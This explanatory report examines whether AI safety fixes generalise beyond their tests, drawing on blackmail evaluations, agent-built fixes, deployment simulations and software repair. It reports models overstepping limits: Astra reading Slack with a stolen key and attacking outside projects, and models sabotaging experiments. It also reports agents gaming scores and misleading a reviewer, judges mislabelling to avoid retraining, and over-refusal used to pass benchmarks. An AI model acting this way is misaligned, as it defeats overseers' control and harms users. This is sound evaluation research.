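Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, where Kutasov and colleagues changed only the data used for further training.

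Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are not equally strong evidence, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on very similar scenarios and Opus 4.5 and its successors were not. However, the later models' training data may have included discussion of the blackmail scenario, a possibility Anthropic could rule out for Haiku 4.5.

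Kutasov and colleagues think training on test-like cases is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular *jailbreak* (a trick that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse). If the developers want to stop only that trick, examples of it represent the whole failure bucket. But the researchers saw blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure.

Developers who diagnose a problem as narrow may be wrong, so they still need to check for others like it. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026, it reran jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing as regression tests and separately used automated attackers to search for new ones.

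### Fixes that had to pass several tests

Anthropic's experiments varied the training material. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show that the choice of test used to develop a fix can matter as much as the material. They had AI agents look for fixes to ten failures in small, freely available models. The failures included deception, jailbreaks, *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and *prompt injection* (obeying an instruction hidden in material the model is processing).

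Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model, received a score and tried again. Between them, the agents usually optimised their methods on three to five benchmarks per failure. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a fix achieved:

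(score after the fix − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* values together and takes the *n*th root. A fix that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third scores 32%, although the ordinary average is 55%. A fix that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing very well on one kind of question and ignoring the others.

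Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. It had to test the same mechanism as the other benchmarks, because a fix for one cause of a failure may not affect another. For example, a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies because somebody told it to. The hidden benchmark also had to use different material, and it could differ in three ways:

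| What changed | Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Power seeking | Mainly choices in a set of text adventure games | Other games from the same collection |
| Domain | Making claims that a source does not support | Answers based on source documents | Checking whether summaries are consistent with their sources |
| Format | Prompt injection | Attacks written into text prompts | Attacks on an agent that uses software tools |

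Of the ten hidden benchmarks, two changed only the scenario, six changed the domain, and two changed both the domain and the format. Most were therefore harder tests of generalisation than new questions from the same source would have been.

The best-scoring fix beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If fixes had no effect outside the benchmarks the agents optimised, the chance of beating the untrained model would be about even on each hidden benchmark, and ten wins out of ten would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 tries. On the optimised benchmarks, the fixes closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Those percentages are probably a little too high because each winner was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, but the results on the hidden benchmarks don't have this bias.

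Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading fixes, so they needed a separate test to evaluate the ones they chose. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model writes new scenarios, converses with the model being tested, and scores its worst behaviour. Models trained with the chosen fixes did better than untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The fixes also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had trained.

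### What happened with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best fix closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents. Each team optimised its fixes for a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 fixes. The best fix from a typical agent closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then tested each team's best fix on three benchmarks it had not been optimised for. Each fix's average change was within 0.03 of zero, with scores rising on one benchmark and falling on the other two.

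The agents in these experiments had never seen the questions on the benchmark they optimised for. Their fixes worked on unseen questions of the same style but failed when the style changed. If held-out test scenarios come from the same template as the training scenarios, a safety fix could also pass the test but fail on other kinds of scenarios.

A single benchmark also favoured models that refused too much. Chen and colleagues disqualified fixes that made a model reject too many harmless requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, the disqualified fixes closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, so it would pass almost any replay of old jailbreaks.

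Further progress on the optimised benchmarks sometimes brought little benefit elsewhere. Chen and colleagues took four deception fixes from different points in the ranking and audited each 100 times on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. A fix from the bottom of the ranking slightly improved the benchmark score but worsened the audit score to 8.1. One from the middle scored 5.4, and the overall winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, a fix from the middle of the ranking lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it only slightly further, to 2.1. Eight fixes are too few to show whether the gains stop or just slow down. But a team watching only its benchmark scores could have believed it was still making rapid progress when its audit scores had almost stopped improving.

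The study disqualified any fix that clearly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but the check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported fixes, and five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but it would be surprising for all ten scores to fall by chance. Along with making the models safer, the fixes may have made them worse at doing what users ask.

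### Agents that tried their luck

A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, the agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

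Only one of these attempts reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a fix that already worked well. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 from their results. People can make the same error without meaning to cheat. Writing down the number of runs in advance and reporting every one prevents it.

In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best fix scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. The agent had optimised the audit score directly, so the result shows how much progress an agent can make towards a measurable target, but it is weaker evidence of generalisation than the results on the ten hidden benchmarks.

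### Training for good conduct in general

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study of training that did not target any particular failure. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues defined 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks, and generated realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 areas of life. In one conversation, a user writing about a bowel disease asks whether a study the model cited earlier is real. The model earns reward for plainly withdrawing the claim and offering only evidence the user can check.

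These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement-learning data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. The comparison model trained for just as long on the standard mixture alone. The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

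A stricter experiment used only health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. One of these checks whether the model cheats on coding tasks that it cannot complete honestly, and its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the reverse experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues left out all the health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

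To check whether the conversations alone could explain the improvement, they also trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, much as it depended on the quality of the responses in Anthropic's experiments.

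Part of the improvement came from the new model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusal is often the right answer in a safety test, but this increase means some users would get less help. The extra refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the questions that neither model refused.

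Whether these tests were unlike the training depends partly on how "unlike" is defined. A conversation about a made-up medical study and a programming task with an opportunity to cheat look very different, but both call for honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as part of their hypothesis, which is that a few underlying tendencies influence behaviour in many situations. If so, developers who can strengthen the right tendency could improve behaviour across them. But the results are less informative about failures that don't come from dishonesty, recklessness or another targeted trait, such as when a model forgets an instruction after ten hours of work.

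### When training teaches a model to recognise tests

Training on test-like cases may also increase a model's evaluation awareness. Suppose every artificial scenario contains a secret useful for blackmail and a message that the model is about to be shut down. Training on thousands of these scenarios could teach the model to avoid harming people, or to behave well only when those two details appear together.

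Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists ways that training can spoil a safety measurement. One is that training against honeypots might make a model more aware of evaluations, particularly if the training scenarios and the tests come from the same process and real use looks different. The article offers this as a conjecture and doesn't measure the effect.

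In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained models not to *scheme*, or secretly pursue aims of their own. The training reduced covert misbehaviour in situations unlike those used in training, but the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement would last in real use.

Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by interfering with the model's awareness of being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's results from suppressing the patterns inside that model associated with recognising a test. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly following harmful instructions and helping with misuse, while other evaluations changed little. Anthropic says the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real life than it is in tests, or that wondering whether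 a request is a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this outside tests. Suppression reduced what the model said about being tested more than it reduced its unspoken awareness, so the experiment probably did not show how the model would behave with no awareness at all.

Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in a fictional laboratory where they had objected to an experiment that was about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test in 12 of 20 runs, and secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those. It also secretly sabotaged the experiment in four of the eight runs where it didn't mention a test. The sample was small, but there was no sign that suspecting a test made this model more careful. Developers can't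 correct for test awareness just by assuming that every test result is too favourable.

Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at the 16 of their 53 evaluations that used material from real conversations with OpenAI's models. Artificial test scenarios could not explain an improvement on these. The model trained on good traits did better on 14 of the 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The smaller gain might mean that some of the improvement depended on the model recognising tests. Ordinary requests may also leave less room for improvement, since most don't tempt a model to misbehave.

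### Why some fixes carried over

The similarity of training data to the test was a poor guide to whether a fix would generalise. Training on Anthropic's near-copies of the tests produced low misbehaviour rates on those tests but no improvement on the audit. Training on conversations about power grids and copyright disputes improved both. In OpenAI's study, training on health conversations changed how a model behaved when writing code.

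The successful fixes gave the model a reason or a standard that applied beyond the examples. Anthropic's better responses explained why blackmail or sabotage was wrong, and OpenAI rewarded its model for meeting specific standards of honesty and caution. In both studies, most of the benefit disappeared when the training kept the same or similar situations but left out the reasons or standards. This suggests checking a developer's description of a fix for such a reason or standard, because training a model on 10,000 examples of refusing is little evidence that it will refuse in a new kind of situation.

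Chen and colleagues' agents often succeeded without teaching explicit reasons. Many of their fixes used the small models' own answers as training targets. As far as the experiments can show, those fixes generalised because they had to improve on several benchmarks at once. A fix that depended on the wording of one benchmark gained nothing on the others and scored zero. The winning deception fix, for example, trained a model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to learn to correct the falsehood and accept the truth, because contradicting everything would fail half the examples.

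This evidence is limited. The prompt-injection experiment involved one team and one benchmark, and the jailbreak experiment tested one small model. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two sizes of Claude, and say they don't fully understand why some of their methods worked. The studies give developers good reasons to prefer broad fixes, but no way to tell in advance whether a particular fix is broad enough.

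### From experiments to working agents

Most of these tests are much shorter and simpler than the work that agents now do. Chen and colleagues audited their ten main fixes in conversations of at most five turns, while OpenAI's model in the speedrun case spent an hour getting past restrictions. A fix that works for five turns may fail once a model has filled its memory with hours of other material. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only during work that lasts days, and they expect developers will need many long runs to observe them reliably.

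A fix also has to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a small model through further reinforcement learning, and the versions that started out better behaved remained so relative to the others. But that training was meant to make the model less harmful. Developers also train agents to complete difficult tasks, which can reward them for ignoring obstacles, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes last through extensive training on other tasks.

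Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how much this affected their behavior more generally. On a general test of misalignment, the score fell by 0.08 for the model that had been rewarded for good traits and by 0.36 for a model that had not gone through any reinforcement learning. The difference could therefore come from the trait training or from reinforcement learning in general.

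Researchers also continue to find new failures in new situations. Lynch and colleagues looked for them in models from several developers, including Claude models released after Anthropic had largely eliminated blackmail in its test. In the fictional laboratory, Claude Opus 4.8 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in five of 20 runs, although it told the team what it had done. In another test, several Claude models had to judge whether a different model had followed its instructions. When told that the correct label would be used to train future models out of a refusal they approved of, the Claude models often gave the wrong label, even though they acknowledged the refusal in their reasoning.

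These failures involve different temptations, and in some cases the model acted to prevent harm, so they don't show that the blackmail fix stopped working. They do show why Kutasov and colleagues describe Opus 4.5's rate of 0% as a result on their current tests and not a guarantee about other situations. The five runs out of 20 can't be read as a rate for real use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to suit particular models.

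## Replaying past failures compared with replaying ordinary use

OpenAI has tested how well two kinds of replay predict how often users will meet a failure in new ChatGPT models (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). One kind uses *Challenging Prompts*, a set of tests taken from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The other uses a large random sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI compared the forecasts from both with how the models behaved after release.

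OpenAI's Challenging Prompts work much like an incident replay on a larger scale. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes them as deliberately difficult and warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 21% of the harassment prompts. In ordinary use, about 63 of every 100,000 replies broke the harassment policy, which is about 330 times lower. Regression to the mean can also distort the scores, because OpenAI chose prompts that had produced failures.

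### How a simulated release works

The method that starts from ordinary conversations is called *deployment simulation*. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave when it replaced GPT-5.2, it goes through five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real ChatGPT.
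3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers settle the instructions that a grading model will follow for each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, the grading model applies the same instructions to a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies.

Each replay covers only one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns of conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

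Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

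The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Predicting which failures would become more common

Challenging Prompts cover nine of the categories, all of them disallowed content. With three changes of model, that gives 27 cases where both methods could predict whether the real rate would rise or fall.

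| Change in the real rate | Cases | Deployment simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

For large changes, the random sample did much better. For small ones, neither method did much better than tossing a coin.

Five cases account for the whole difference in the first row. Three concern extremism, where no model in the comparison gave an unsafe answer to any Challenging Prompt. The score stayed at zero and so predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten, a gap too small to mean much. But the extremism cases do show a weakness in Challenging Prompts. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate in ordinary use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies,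 and a test that every model passes can't detect such a rise. Regression tests have the same weakness once a system passes all of them.

The other two cases concern violent wrongdoing, where Challenging Prompts gave the wrong direction of change. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe answers to these prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. The simulation predicted a fall from 26 to 14. A model can evidently get worse on the hardest old cases while improving in ordinary use.

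### Forecasting the rates themselves

Williams and colleagues had to convert scores on Challenging Prompts into forecasts of real violation rates. For each category, they plotted three earlier models' scores against their real rates on logarithmic scales, fitted a straight line and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score. A line fitted to three points can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

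The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts made before the release and 0.006 with the revised forecasts. The researchers then found a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it improved those estimates. They don't treat the final result as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the correction.

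They also compared the simulation with an even simpler forecast, that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The score for each category was

−[*r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *r* is the observed rate and *p* the forecast. Lower is better. Under this rule, being wrong by a factor of two costs more for a common behaviour than for a rare one, so a few categories largely decided the average. The simulation's greatest success was misreporting tool results, which rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 against a forecast of 198. Its greatest loss was invented facts, where it forecast 127 and the real rate was 322. GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been a much better guess.

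The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The first comparison favors the simulation, because picking the categories that changed guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

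Two summary figures look better. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's own account of the study, reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But common failures tend to stay common from one model to the next, and rare ones rare, so even a crude forecast can correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

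### Errors from an imperfect reconstruction

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall, whereas the rate roughly tripled.

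Williams and colleagues could trace such errors because they also replayed GPT-5.4 in its own conversations after the release. Call the rate in that replay *s*. Then

forecast / real rate = (forecast / *s*) × (*s* / real rate).

GPT-5.4 writes the replies in both the numerator and the denominator of the first ratio. Only the conversations differ, so this ratio measures how much people's requests had changed since GPT-5.2. In the second ratio, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so the difference comes from the simulated environment. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

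With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore have accounted for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT used, a mismatch they have since corrected.

In 200,000 simulated conversations, GPT-5.4 would have produced three or four cases of calculator hacking, compared with about 70 in the same number of real ones. A useless fix tested in simulation could therefore easily have appeared to work. Replaying the old system as a control would have shown the developers that it rarely failed there either, but couldn't have made the missing failures occur. If the simulated environment lowers both systems' failure rates by the same factor, the ratio between them is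 still correct, but developers need many more runs to measure it.

Before testing a fix, developers can check for this problem by replaying the current system on a sample of its own recent work and comparing the results with the record. If a failure is common in the record but rare in the replay, the reconstruction is missing something that helps cause it.

Real rates drift even when the model stays the same, so developers who simply compare them before and after a fix could mistake drift for an effect of the fix. In the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that drift may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions.

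### Replaying agents that use tools

Agents are harder to replay because a single task can involve hundreds of actions on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Restoring all of these systems is often impossible, and running an unreleased model on the live ones could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

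To measure realism, the researchers showed a language model judge the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. A judge that can't tell them apart would pick the simulated ending half the time. With a basic simulator, the judge picked it only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, improving the judge as they went, so a different judge might still find flaws.

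The original run is useful partly because it records the errors and lost connections that occurred, and unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehaviour. It helps the simulator less when the new model acts differently from the old one. A working fix is supposed to change what the model does, so the simulator has the least information to use when the fix takes effect.

OpenAI has since used the method on a larger change, the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on 54,218 ordinary tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, of a kind that a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53% (95% confidence interval roughly 30% to 69%). In one of the flagged runs, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages,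 when the user had only asked about duplicate notifications.

The difference between Sol and Astra was much larger in a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut near each one. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says that it didn't build training exercises to match this test, although its training did penalise cheating in general. The two results are compatible because they measure different behaviours in different settings. But a reader who saw only the result of this test might think that Astra had stopped overstepping its authority, when in ordinary work it still did so about half as often as Sol.

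Some of the halving could also come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts.

### Does the model notice?

A replay of real conversations should look less like a test than a scenario somebody invented. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures of evaluation awareness:

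| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked to judge the transcript, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how somebody will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Models mostly recognized the conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. Williams and colleagues found that simulated use was much closer to real use on all three measures, and that it raised slightly less suspicion than real use did. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because tool errors and files that change unexpectedly make a model suspect a test, and the simpler simulations contain fewer of them.

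Tests can use real conversations without sampling them at random. OpenAI points out that many of its conventional tests also come from real traffic and avoid obvious artificial cues. A replay built from an incident could avoid those cues too if the reconstruction is good enough.

The advantage is smaller for agents. In the 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Evaluation awareness is therefore a less likely explanation for the improvement, although this check would miss suspicions that a model never wrote down.

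### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of them. These conversations are unrepresentative of current use. About two-thirds have only one or two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

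Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations but still useful. In the main study, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with the private conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the original conversations were with older models that never did this. A replay can therefore reveal a failure that was absent from the original conversation. Williams and colleagues found the same with private data, and their audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. However, they ran the audit after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

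The method was much less accurate for failures that arise in situations WildChat rarely contains. For six categories related to work by agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several developers by how often each misbehaved on WildChat. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, the auditing tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary chats pick up a general tendency that also shows in extreme situations or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults.

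### Sampling from all use or from one bucket

The study compared whole releases, which differ in many ways at once, rather than one system with and without a particular fix. A uniform sample can be very inefficient for testing a single fix.

Suppose that in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a user's instruction conflicts with a document just before an irreversible action. The model handles 20% of these conflicts wrongly, and a fix reduces that to 1%. Other failures, which the fix doesn't affect, occur in 50 of every 100,000 conversations. The developers could test the fix on 100,000 conversations drawn uniformly from all use, or on 200 held-out scenarios from the failure bucket.

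| Expected number | 100,000 ordinary conversations | 200 scenarios from the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of this kind | 10 | 200 |
| Conflicts handled wrongly before the fix | 2 | 40 |
| Conflicts handled wrongly after the fix | 0.1 | 2 |
| Other failures | 50 | Outside the test |

In the uniform sample, the total number of failures falls from 52 to about 50, but chance alone typically changes it by about seven. Counting only mishandled conflicts doesn't help much, because the unfixed model has a 14% chance of mishandling none in all 100,000 conversations. The developers would need two million ordinary conversations to expect the 40 failures that 200 runs from the bucket produce.

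The bucket test also doesn't measure how often these conflicts occur, which determines how many failures the fix prevents in ordinary use. If they occur in one conversation out of 10,000, the fix prevents 1.9 failures per 100,000 conversations. If they occur in one out of 100, it prevents 190. The test would also miss side effects elsewhere. If the fix made the model mislead users in one ordinary conversation out of 1,000, failures in the uniform sample would rise from about 50 to 150, but the bucket results would still show a success.

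So a test within the bucket shows whether the fix works on the kind of failure it was meant for, and a uniform sample shows what users will experience overall. As with the coverage map, developers can combine the two by weighting each bucket's failure rate by its share of ordinary use. They can estimate the shares by sorting a uniform sample into buckets, whether or not the model failed, and then measure the failure rates with extra tests in the buckets that worry them. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues propose a similar method called *stratified sampling*, which deliberately draws more of the risky conversations and then corrects for the oversampling.

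Challenging Prompts serve neither purpose well, because they were selected for past failures and so are a biased sample even of their own category. OpenAI's July replay has the same limitation.

### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing no example. A sample of a million conversations would miss a failure that occurs once in ten million about 90% of the time. If hundreds of millions of people use the model, that failure could still happen every day.

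More sampling doesn't reveal a failure if the old conversations never create an opportunity for it. Conversations with earlier models may contain few situations that test the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model, and simulating one reply at a time can't reproduce a model's hour-long effort to get around a restriction.

Severe failures therefore still need tests designed to find them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another model simulated all the tools. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, in some runs inventing false identities to win developers' trust. It went beyond the intended limits in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.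 Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. But the exercises revealed a type of failure that OpenAI had little chance of finding in 54,218 ordinary coding tasks.

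## The record of fixes in software and driverless cars

Engineers who repair ordinary software can measure overfitting in a fix more cleanly than AI developers. They can write two independent sets of tests for a small program, build the fix using one set and judge it with the other. The clearest results come from *automated program repair*, in which a tool keeps changing a faulty program until it passes all its tests.

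GenProg, an early and much-studied tool, starts with a program that fails at least one test. It makes a batch of random patches that delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the program. It then combines and alters the patches that pass the most tests until one passes every test. The tests are its development cases and its only information about what the program should do.

### Programs repaired until their tests passed

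Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs that students had submitted as homework. One program finds the median of three numbers, and another turns a score into a grade. Each program had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote the first set, of six to nine tests, from the assignment's requirements. The second set had six to ten tests, mostly generated by software, that exercised every branch of a correct solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and the simpler TrpAutoRepair, built patches using the first set, and the researchers scored those patches on the second.

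Each tool found a patch for a little under 60% of the programs it tried. Every patch passed all the tests used to build it, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Many of the programs would have failed some held-out tests before the repair, so the patches did not cause all of the shortfall. But when a program had already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out behaviour than to fix it. Those programs most resemble a language model that usually behaves well and occasionally fails.

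Patches were better when the tools had more tests to work with. When each group of patches was run on the tests used to build the other group, the patches built with the instructor's tests did much better than those built with the generated tests. This fits Hollander's advice to derive a failure bucket from the requirement the system violated.

The students overfitted about as much as the tools did. They could submit their homework as often as they liked, and they never saw the tests, only how many each attempt had passed. Hiding such a small set of tests gave little protection when students could keep trying.

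In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked patches for much larger programs. Earlier papers had credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of those 55, none of the patches gave the right output even on the tests they had passed, because some of the tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. GenProg had produced a correct patch for two of the 105 defects.

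Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass the tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting part of the program. If a feature sometimes crashes and no test requires the feature to work, removing it is the easiest way to pass. Some of the deletions removed safety checks and created new security flaws. To see how far deletion alone could go, Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that can do little else, and compared it with GenProg and two related tools:

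| Tool | Defects with a patch that passed the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 18 of 105 | 2 |
| RSRepair (another name for TrpAutoRepair) | 10 of 24 | 2 |
| AE | 27 of 105 | 3 |
| Kali | 27 of 105 | 3 |

The safety equivalent of Kali is a fix that makes a model refuse nearly everything, like the most extreme of the jailbreak fixes that Chen and colleagues disqualified.

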